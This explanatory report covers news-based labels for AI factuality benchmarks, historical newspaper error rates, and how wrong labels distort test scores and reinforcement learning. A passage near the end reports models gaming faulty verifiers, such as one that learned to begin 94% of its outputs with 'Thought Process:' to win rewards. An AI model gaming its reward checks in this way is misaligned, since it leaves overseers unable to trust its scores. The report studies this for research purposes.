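For NewsBench, the evaluation company Forum AI had senior journalists, former officials and intelligence professionals write standards for factuality, neutrality and source quality. Subject specialists labelled examples, and the senior experts settled the specialists' disagreements. Forum AI then revised the instructions for the AI judges that apply the standards until their verdicts were close enough to the experts'. In May 2026 the judges rated the answers that four models with web search gave to 3,135 prompts. About half the prompts came from Reddit and other online discussions, and experts or language models wrote the rest.

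The factuality judge searches for evidence on each atomic claim in an answer. Wilde and colleagues report these results:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 24.6% | 11.5 | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 19.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 17.0 | 81.5 |

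A small difference in the rate of false claims can become a large difference in the share of answers that contain one. Gemini and Grok made false claims at similar rates, but Grok's answers were much longer, so each had more chances to include a false claim.

Claude had the best source score but also the highest rate of false claims. Both are possible because the source score depends only on the kind of source an answer cites and whether a state controls that source. The judge doesn't check whether the source supports the claim, and the average excludes answers that cite nothing. In an example from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. An answer that cited NPR would get a good source score even if it badly misread the article.

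The experts often disagreed about which claims were true. On a test set of about 300 claims, their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much more about neutrality (0.72) and the type of source (0.83). Wilde and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to how strictly each expert read a claim. The neutrality standard may also have been easier to apply because it was a flowchart.

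The AI judge scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' final labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, so the rarer false claims count equally. A fifth of the test claims were false, so a judge that called every claim true would score 0.44 but match the experts on 80% of the claims, more than the AI judge's 74%. Forum AI said in its launch post that its judges reached 86% agreement with the experts, which is close to the paper's result for neutrality but well above the one for factuality.

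The judge's main error was rejecting claims that the experts accepted. The published averages imply that it rejected about a quarter of such claims in the test set, yet in the full evaluation it rejected fewer than 5% of any model's claims. The test claims were probably much harder than usual, in which case the test doesn't show how accurate the false-claim rates in the table are. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the others is too large to dismiss, but the order of the other three is less certain.

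A senior fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable weakness. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that roughly 85% of the judge's flags were correct or defensible, counting this 60% and the false claims that the judge had correctly caught.

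That figure favors the judge because the review gave it credit for flagging ambiguous claims, which the guidelines told experts to call true. The review also covered only false alarms, not false claims that the judge had missed. Still, it shows that some of the experts' labels were wrong or doubtful, even after two specialists had checked each claim and a senior expert had settled their disputes.

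### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the charity tested five models. Full Fact's staff wrote benchmark answers and annotated the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

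Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many questions accurately, and that none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Several presented a rule that applied in only one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A label for such a question therefore needs a place as well as an as-of date, since the same answer can be right in England and wrong in Scotland.

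Asking the same questions repeatedly shows whether a chatbot's errors are consistent, which a single round can't show. A chatbot that scores 90% could always fail the same tenth of the questions, or it could fail each question one day in ten, in which case users can't tell whether they are asking on a day when it will fail. The problem also occurs outside news. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%.

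Full Fact asked each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for 70 days, which is a good way to follow how answers change. But the resulting 1,540 answers per chatbot cover only 22 subjects, so they are a poor basis for estimating how accurate a chatbot is on the news in general.

### Tests made only of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits chatbots using claims that it has already found to be false and that are spreading online. It tests each claim with three kinds of prompt, which its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls innocent (asking whether the claim is true), leading (assuming that it is) and malign (seeking help to spread it). Responding well to a malign prompt partly means refusing, so these prompts test a chatbot's safeguards as much as its knowledge.

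In an audit published in September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Euronews (2025) gives individual rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 46% for Perplexity, which had repeated none the year before.

The 35% is the failure rate on questions about known falsehoods, not the share of all chatbot answers that are false. If one question in a hundred concerned such a claim, that rate would mean falsehoods in 0.35% of answers. The test also includes no true claims, so a chatbot that denied every surprising report would get a perfect score, even though it would deny a great deal of real news. To measure whether a chatbot can tell true from false, a tester would have to add true claims that sound just as unlikely, which a news archive could supply.

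NPR, the American public radio network, ran a similar test with NewsGuard in July 2026, without the malign prompts. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NPR compared the answers of six chatbots with NewsGuard's fact checks. To pass, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. On average the chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

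Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Under its strict rule about the opening, NPR did not count such answers as successes. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection about rare questions is fair if someone takes the result as a general accuracy rate, but it doesn't affect the finding about these claims.

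The choice of falsehoods also changes the result. An August 2026 NewsGuard audit tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). The result is weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle a false claim about a different subject, such as a British by-election.

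The timing of a test also matters, because a published fact check can give a model the answer. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Before publication, several models said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real, and all of them corrected themselves afterwards. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine.

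Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. OpenAI replied that the test had not used the ordinary ChatGPT product and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections weaken any conclusion about what typical users see. They matter less for the comparison before and after publication, because Full Fact asked the models the same questions both times.

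A test run after publication may thus measure only whether a chatbot can find the article that supplied the label. The same caution applies to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, in which the best macro F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The summaries presumably made PolitiFact's conclusions plain, so the gain shows how useful good evidence is, but it shows much less about whether the models could judge a claim that nobody had yet checked.

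Fact-checkers' labels sometimes contradict published news. In June 2025, The Telegraph and News Corp's Australian site News.com.au reported a claim that mysterious Chinese transport planes were flying to Iran. The airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace, and NewsGuard classed the claim as false. NewsGuard had given The Telegraph a reliability score of 75 out of 100 and News.com.au a score of 100. A developer who based a label on either article would have marked correct chatbot answers as wrong.

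### Answers from outside the news

For some questions, a developer can use information from the body that decides the answer instead of journalism. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses gov.uk, the British government's website. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 of the site's pages, covering benefits, taxes, immigration and other services. It phrased the questions like posts on online forums and adapted them to imaginary people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK. The team used a single source because they considered the government the only authority on its own rules and thought a web search might return outdated or false information.

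The score is F1@K, with K set to the number of facts in the expected answer. Without examples in the prompt, the 11 models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

These scores look too high. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers, which average 500 characters. An average F1 of 0.87 is possible only if the verifier accepted at least 77% of Claude's claims on average. Either it counted the same facts several times in different words, or it accepted claims that the expected answers didn't contain. A weak verifier can make scores unreliable even when the source is authoritative, and this one was the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also one of the 11 models under test. However, Majithia and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of 100 outputs.

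Official sources cover a narrow range of questions. A gov.uk page can show how much a benefit pays, but not whether a minister was right to say that it reduces poverty, or what the minister said about it last night. The answers also go out of date when the rules change. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test, avoids this by asking short questions whose answers should stay the same. It is therefore suitable for checking what a model remembers from training, but not whether it can follow the news.

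A developer could combine these sources by using different ones for different claims. For the vote in Halvern, the council's minutes would be better evidence than the agency's story because they record the vote directly. But the minutes might not appear for weeks, and they probably wouldn't include the mayor's prediction or how many people work at the plant. A developer would also have to collect minutes from thousands of councils in different formats, whereas a licensed news feed would deliver the agency's account the next morning.

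## How often is published journalism wrong, and do corrections repair it?

A licensed feed could deliver a news agency's account of the Halvern vote the next morning, but a label based on that account is only as accurate as the reporting. Since 1936, researchers have measured how often newspapers get facts wrong. Most of them count articles that contain errors, but a labeller needs the share of individual claims that are false, so their figures need converting.

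### Asking the people in the story

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed them to people named in the articles and asked them to point out any errors. Those who replied found errors in 46% of the articles. Later researchers kept the method because it is simple and because people who took part in an event can easily spot a wrong name or date.

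The largest survey of news sources about newspaper accuracy was published in 2005 by Scott Maier, who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to one of the main people cited in each. Of those people, 68% replied, and they reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. The rate ranged from 42% to 57% across the newspapers. Some accounts of the survey give 61% instead because that figure also counts "subjective" errors, such as leaving out something important, as Jonathan Stray explains in a review of this research.

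Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional papers in each country. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones. Half of the Swiss sources replied, but only 15% of the Italians did, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. The 154 stories behind the Italian figure may therefore not be typical.

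The commonest errors were much the same in Switzerland and the United States. Sources rated severity from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

| Error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
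| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |

Most of these errors seemed fairly minor to the people who reported them. They may matter more to a labeller, because a test that asks for a job title or a number gives no partial credit for an answer that is almost right. The figures for headlines are also a reason for caution about labels made from headlines alone, like those of Tang and colleagues.

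### How far to trust the surveys

The method relies on news sources being right, but they can be biased. Someone who regrets a remark may remember it differently from the reporter. When American sources gave reasons for the errors, only about 1% said they had supplied wrong information themselves. A 1982 study by Tillinghast questioned reporters as well as sources. The reporters often stood by their stories, and Tillinghast concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion. Misquotation, the most common complaint in the American survey, is especially open to such disputes.

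Sources can also miss errors. Halvern's mayor could check her own quotation but might not know how many people work at the plant. And an earlier American study found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

Fact-checking by outsiders avoids some of these problems. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 2009 Irish study in which researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items and found only 25 without an error. The sample is small, but the result is close to the surveys' results, so aggrieved sources probably don't explain most of the errors reported in the surveys. Television may be more accurate, since people who had appeared on local news in Cleveland rated the factual accuracy of individual stories relatively high in a Kent State University survey, according to NewsLab.

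A bigger problem for AI developers is that the American and European surveys covered regional papers and left out agency stories. In Germany, Baerns (1999) found that about 90% of agency news was correct, and Breiden (2002) traced most factual errors in agency copy to the press releases it was based on. These findings are encouraging for a developer with an agency licence, but neither study used Charnley's method, so the difference in accuracy between agencies and newspapers may be smaller than it appears.

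The surveys are also old. In the studies that Stray lists, which span seven decades, between 41% and 61% of stories had errors. But the latest study predates many newsroom job cuts and any use of chatbots by reporters.

### From wrong articles to wrong claims

A story with one wrong date may still supply many correct labels. To estimate the share of claims that are wrong, suppose that each story contains n checkable claims and that each claim has the same independent chance e of being wrong. The share of stories with at least one error is then

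**A = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

and so

**e = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n)**

If A is 48% and each story has 20 claims, e is about 3.2%. The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Assumption | Stories with an error | Claims per story | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier's US result | 48% | 20 | 3.2% |
| Shorter stories | 48% | 10 | 6.3% |
| Longer stories | 48% | 40 | 1.6% |
| The Swiss result | 60% | 20 | 4.5% |
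| Sources are wrong about half the flawed US stories | 24% | 20 | 1.4% |
| Baerns's result for agencies | 10% | 20 | 0.5% |

The second row also covers longer stories in which the source can judge only ten of the claims.

Errors are not really independent, since a rushed or confused reporter is likely to make several. In Maier's follow-up study of ten newspapers, as described in the online magazine Slate, sources reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 flawed stories. That is 2.1 per flawed story, whereas the formula, which assumes independence, predicts about 1.3. Averaged over all the stories that sources reviewed, there were 1.05 errors per story, so if each story contained 20 claims, 5.3% of claims would be wrong.

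But that count includes bad headlines, misspellings and disputed quotations, which a labeller can mostly avoid. In the 14-paper survey, the percentages for wrong numbers, job titles, names, times, places, dates, addresses and ages add up to 35, which means at least 0.35 such errors per story, or nearly 2% of claims. A reasonable guess for local newspaper stories is therefore that about 3% of claims are wrong, though anything from 1% to 6% is plausible. That is enough to matter when strong models' scores differ by only a few points. The estimate excludes any mistakes that the labelling model adds.

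At 3.2%, a story like the one about Halvern, with eight claims, would have a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim.

### Why a missing correction proves little

Maier looked for corrections to the 1,220 flawed stories and found 23, a rate of just under 2%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. A developer who discarded every article that carries a correction would therefore have removed only 23 of the flawed stories.

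Maier writes in Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, that only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about the errors they found. Others thought the mistake too small to matter, doubted that a correction would help, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 stories, but the newspapers corrected only four. Some editors may have had good reason to refuse, since reporters and sources often disagree. Yet many editors and reporters believed that detected errors are "always" corrected.

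Sources found errors in 49.1% of the stories they reviewed. If a developer removed the 23 corrected stories, 48.6% of the remaining stories would still contain a reported error.

The number of corrections is a poor guide to an outlet's accuracy for the same reason. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by email and on a free phone line. Slate argues that the rise reflects diligence more than carelessness. After NPR adopted a stricter policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. A developer who chose outlets with few corrections could easily end up with those that correct the smallest share of their errors. Some news organisations also remove mistaken articles from their websites without explanation, so there is no correction to count.

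Corrections are more useful for studying the kinds of errors an outlet makes. *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times* (Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, 2024) examined 576 corrections to the newspaper's articles about COVID-19. Of the 245 that concerned the disease or the response to it, 55% fixed a statement that had made the situation look worse than it was, and 24% fixed one that had made it look better. Most of the rest fixed errors that had done neither.

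Haslam and colleagues conclude that the newspaper's errors tended to increase fear. Vinay Prasad, one of the three researchers, was a prominent critic of pandemic restrictions and discloses that he earns money from podcasts and newsletters. His background doesn't make the counts wrong, but the study required judgment at several points. For instance, it classified reporting too low a vaccination rate or too late a reopening date as an overstatement. Two coders classified the corrections separately, then settled their differences. Their initial agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

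The study's main weakness is that it covers only errors the newspaper corrected. If readers complained more about figures that were too high than about ones that were too low, overstatements would be overrepresented among the corrected errors. The study also assumes that an unbiased newspaper would overstate and understate figures equally often, which may not be true for fast-changing statistics. But if uncorrected errors have the same imbalance, it would be a problem for labels, because errors that lean one way don't cancel out in a large sample.

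The median correction came one day after publication. A developer who waited a day before making labels would catch at least half of the paper's eventual corrections, with almost no downside.

### Checking before publication

A few magazines employ people to check articles before they appear. The German weekly Der Spiegel has about 70 checkers, many of them specialists, who underline every verifiable statement in a manuscript and look for evidence. Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, a collection of papers from a 2010 conference, cites a student's thesis that counted 1,153 changes made by the checkers in a single issue. These changes corrected 559 errors and 400 inaccuracies, not counting spelling and style, and the student rated more than 85% of these errors and inaccuracies as relevant.

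Those errors were in drafts, so they show how many a publisher without a fact-checking department might print, rather than how accurate the printed magazine was. Even for that purpose the figure may be too high, because Spiegel's writers may be less careful when they know that someone will check their work. In a 2006 survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six had such a department.

Peter Canby, who ran the checking department at The New Yorker, told the same conference that an issue typically contained one or two small mistakes. That would be an extremely low error rate for a whole magazine, but it includes only the mistakes that someone noticed. Checkers are also weakest where the reporter is the only witness. In 2018 Der Spiegel admitted that one of its star reporters, Claas Relotius, had invented people and quotations in articles that its fact-checkers had passed.

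Licensing a fact-checked magazine doesn't guarantee that all its articles were checked in the same way. According to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*, Spiegel's checkers may have only about half an hour for an online article, so they concentrate on names, dates, quotations and the reliability of the sources.

### One agency, many copies

Spiegel's checkers have found that a claim can be common in the press and still be false. One writer, relying on a newspaper article, described coffee as the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The magazine's digital archive held 29 articles that made the same claim without giving a source. In trade statistics for 2007, raw coffee ranked behind several other farm products, and it was 18th among commodity contracts traded on exchanges. The checker established this in 20 minutes, and the sentence was removed.

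A labelling program that searched the archive for support would have found 29 apparent confirmations. Professional fact-checkers also run this risk when they rely on other news reports. *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (CJR, 2010) reports that, according to two checkers at Spiegel, their colleagues who cover politics often check claims against other newspapers, while science checkers go to the original scientific papers.

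News agencies spread errors more directly, because their subscribers republish whole stories. In July 2017 the AP reported that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death. But he had survived, and the AP issued a correction six days later. The following March, Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, found the false version still on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News, Fox News and others. Subscribers paste agency copy into their own publishing systems, so a later correction doesn't update the pasted text.

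The AP issued 149 corrections in the month that Poynter examined, and uncorrected versions of more than half of those stories remained online. The AP published 2,000 stories a day, so it corrected about 0.24% of them. The share with errors was probably higher. If the AP corrected half of its flawed stories, about 0.5% of all its stories were flawed, but if it corrected only one in 50, as the regional papers did, about 12% were.

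Copying is still common. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Of these, 16,580 were identical or very similar to others, forming 6,413 groups. AP stories appeared in 1,664 of the groups.

This matters when a developer uses agreement between outlets to confirm a label. If two reporters work independently and each is wrong about 3.2% of the time, both will be wrong about the same claim about once in a thousand cases. If the second article is a copy of the first, the chance of error stays at 3.2%, however many copies the developer finds. In the Volovodyuk case, a majority vote could even have favoured the original error over the correction. The developer should therefore group copies and count each group once, using the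 agency's own latest version. A direct licence helps if the feed includes corrections.

### Articles written by AI

Russell and colleagues gathered their articles mainly to find out how many were written by AI. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

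Some members of the team work for Pangram's maker, but other researchers have found that the detector wrongly flags about 0.08% of human writing. At that rate, false alarms would explain very little of the 9%. A second detector flagged only 78% of a sample that Pangram had labeled AI-generated. Pangram also can't show how a reporter used AI in an article that mixes human and AI writing.

To compare accuracy, the team read 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. They found "hallucinated" claims, their term for invented or incorrect statements, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. One AI-flagged article in The Advocate-Messenger, about the newspaper's own history, gave its print schedule as five days a week instead of two. Another, in the Santa Fe Reporter, gave a government programme's expiry year as 2030 instead of 2027. A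 labeller could easily have turned either error into a question with a short, definite but false answer.

The 5% for human-written articles is far below Maier's 48%, probably because an outside reader can't spot a misquotation or a slightly wrong job title the way the person concerned can. The comparison between human-written and AI-written articles is more informative, although AI-written articles come disproportionately from small papers, whose human-written articles may also be less accurate than average.

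If the rates in these small samples held for the whole collection, about 2.1% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim, and 4.5% would be human-written and contain one. So filtering out AI-written text would leave most of the articles with hallucinated claims.

Filtering would still be worthwhile for a developer who licenses small local papers, because AI use was above 15% at some ownership groups, compared with about 0.7% in the news pages of The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Readers, and presumably licensees, usually can't tell from an article whether AI was used. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed it. A developer who made labels from the rest of those articles could end up rewarding one model for repeating what another had made up.

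## What do wrong labels do to a test score and to a trained model?

If about 3% of the claims in local news stories are wrong, about 3% of the labels made from those stories will be wrong too, plus any errors the labelling model adds. The harm to a test or a trained model depends partly on that error rate, but more on whether the model being tested or trained makes the same errors that appear in the archive.

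### When the mistakes are unrelated

Consider a test of true/false claims. Let a be the model's accuracy, e the label error rate and A the agreement rate. The model matches a label if both are right or if both are wrong, since a true/false claim has only one wrong verdict. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the label errors, then

**A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e**

Solving for a gives

**a = (A − e)/(1 − 2e)**

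Suppose that a model, Model X, has an accuracy of 99% and that 3% of the labels are wrong. In a test of 10,000 claims, the expected counts are:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model X right | 9,603 | 297 |
| Model X wrong | 97 | 3 |

Model X matches 9,606 of the 10,000 labels, an agreement rate of 96.06%. In 297 of the 394 mismatches, or about three-quarters, the label is wrong and the model is right. A developer who studied the mismatches to improve the model would spend most of the time on the archive's errors.

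Even a perfect model would score 97% on this test. But errors of this kind hardly affect comparisons between models, because they shrink every gap by the same 6%. A model that really is one point better will score 0.94 points higher on average.

### When the model repeats the archive's mistakes

Now suppose that a second model, Model Y, repeats every error in the archive and adds its own on another 0.5% of the claims.

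| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 10,000 claims | 100 | 350 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong label | 3 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 96.5% |
| Agreement rate | 96.06% | 99.5% |

Model Y makes three and a half times as many mistakes but beats Model X by more than three points. A more general formula shows why. If m is the share of claims that the model gets wrong and c is the share that both the model and the label get wrong, then

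**A = 1 − m − e + 2c**

The label error rate, e, is the same for every model that takes the test, so it cannot change their ranking. The errors that a model shares with the labels, c, can change it, because a model's wrong answer is marked wrong if the label is right but correct if the label is also wrong.

The earlier formula for accuracy fails here. For Model Y it gives (99.5 − 3)/0.94, or 102.7%. A tester can infer from this impossible result that the errors aren't independent. With 3% of the labels wrong, any score well above 97% should raise the same suspicion.

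A developer who trains and tests on the same archive is likely to end up with something like Model Y. Keeping each story in only one of the two sets doesn't prevent this, because some errors recur in different stories. A random split would put some of Der Spiegel's 29 articles with the false claim about coffee in the training set and some in the test set. The model would learn the claim in training and be marked right for repeating it in the test, while a model trained on trade statistics would be marked wrong. Systematic errors by the labelling model would also appear in both sets. Testing on different outlets from those used in training reduces the overlap, except where they all print the same agency stories.

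The best-known evidence that models pick up label errors comes from image recognition. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the labels of ten widely used test sets. It also compared 34 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Correcting the labels left the models' ranking on the whole test largely unchanged. But on just the mislabelled images, the model that had ranked first fell to 29th after the correction, and the one that had ranked last rose to first.

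Some of this reversal was inevitable, since a model that gives the old label for an image can't also give the new one. But the larger models reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often than the small ones did, and Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the patterns in those mistakes. If 9% of the images had been mislabelled instead of 3%, a small model would have scored higher than a larger one on the corrected labels.

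Correcting wrong labels can change the marks on many answers while barely changing the total score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels on a set of difficult photographs and rescored the best of 103 models. Of the answers originally marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, and of those originally marked right, 13% were now marked wrong, so the model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

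Researchers disagree about how often label errors change a ranking. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models understand how efficient a program is, simulated label error rates of up to about 15% and found very few changes in ranking. It attributes this to a wrong label being wrong for every model at once, so that the effect, which is the e in the formula, largely cancels out. But randomly added errors can't reproduce cases where some models share the errors and others don't.

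Correcting real errors has had larger effects. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a test in which systems translate questions into database queries. The 16 systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and some moved nine. After *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, some of the top models fell to the bottom. In a news test, the number of errors therefore matters less than which models have learned them.

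To check whether a model has memorised a test's published answers, researchers can correct the wrong labels and rescore only the claims whose label changed. A model that had memorised the published answers would lose marks on those claims. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) proposes this method for tests of whether a system can pick the intended meaning of a word.

### Are chatbots already more accurate than the news?

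GPT-5.5's false-claim rate in NewsBench was 0.85%, well below the roughly 3% for newspapers, which might suggest that the best chatbot is already more accurate than the journalism that would be used to grade it.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wilde and colleagues counted only clear contradictions as false, whereas the newspaper surveys counted anything a person in the story considered wrong. The NewsBench judge also relied on evidence from the web, so it would probably pass a press error that nobody had contradicted. The material differs too, because chatbots answering political questions mostly repeat facts that reporters have already established, while the regional papers in the surveys had to establish the facts themselves.

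Even so, label errors limit what an archive can measure. If a model really were wrong on 0.85% of claims and 3% of the labels were wrong, independently of the model's errors, nearly four-fifths of its apparent errors would be label errors.

### What wrong rewards teach

Random errors in pretraining data partly cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the wrong solutions contained random errors, but only 49% when they all followed the same false rule. Three smaller models showed no preference in either case, and a false rule of another type did receive somewhat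 less probability than the correct solution. These models are tiny by current standards and half of their training solutions were wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to the effect of errors in news. The difference between random and consistent errors is more likely to apply there.

In reinforcement learning with true/false labels, a right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e. The average advantage of being right is therefore 1 − 2e, which is also the denominator in the formula for accuracy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a more general version:

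**J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate**

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. For a common training method that compares several answers to the same question, they derive how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes over time:

**dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²**

Here η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary between answers. If J is positive, training reduces the share of wrong answers until they disappear. If J is zero, their share has no systematic trend, and if J is negative, it grows until they dominate. As long as J stays positive, noise therefore affects the speed of learning but not the outcome. Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at J = 0 when they trained a model to write Python programs.

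With 3% of labels wrong, J is 0.94, so training slows only slightly at first, but it slows more when the model is nearly perfect. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

This theory assumes that the verifier errs at random each time it checks an answer, but a wrong label from a news story stays wrong. For that claim, the verifier always rewards the false answer and rejects the true one, so J is −1. An average J of 0.94 can therefore mean that, of 100 facts, 97 are taught correctly and three wrongly. In mathematics, practice on the other problems may make up for the wrongly labelled ones, because they all exercise the same skill. But a model can't work out the date of a council vote from other news stories.

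*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the type of error matters more than the rate. The table gives results from that review and from three experimental papers: *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026).

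| Source | Errors in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi | Reversed on 40% of maths questions | 72.0% correct, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 15% of right programs rejected and 15% of wrong ones accepted | Peak score of 0.899, against 0.892 with 5% of each |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of maths labels wrong | 1.5 points below clean labels |
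| Zhu and Kang | All maths labels wrong | 9.8 points below clean labels |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of labels for database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected labels |
| Egashira and colleagues | Any answer containing "python" accepted | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with clean rewards |

The first two rows suggest that label quality hardly matters, but a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions. Zhu and Kang dispute the more optimistic studies. They re-examined maths labels that earlier researchers had described as entirely wrong and found that at least 16% were right. Once they removed the correct labels, training on the rest worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format.

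Gupta and Joshi think both sides can be right because the two sides studied different errors. Randomly reversed rewards contain no pattern to learn. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were mistakes the model had made before training, and it matched them easily, earning two and a half times as much reward on them as on clean labels. Wrong labels from news could easily be of this second type, because the model may already have seen the press's common errors in pretraining, and a similar model may have written the labels.

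If the damage is proportional to the error rate, Zhu and Kang's result for 10% implies a loss of about half a point at 3%. That is a small loss of general skill, but the figure would not account for the particular false facts the model learned.

Errors in the verifier can be more dangerous than errors in the labels, because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that tended to accept answers with certain opening phrases. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Errors in a programming test that the model couldn't exploit in this way raised its training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected its accuracy on new problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also studies errors already present in a set of programming tests, and notes that Egashira and colleagues inserted theirs on purpose.

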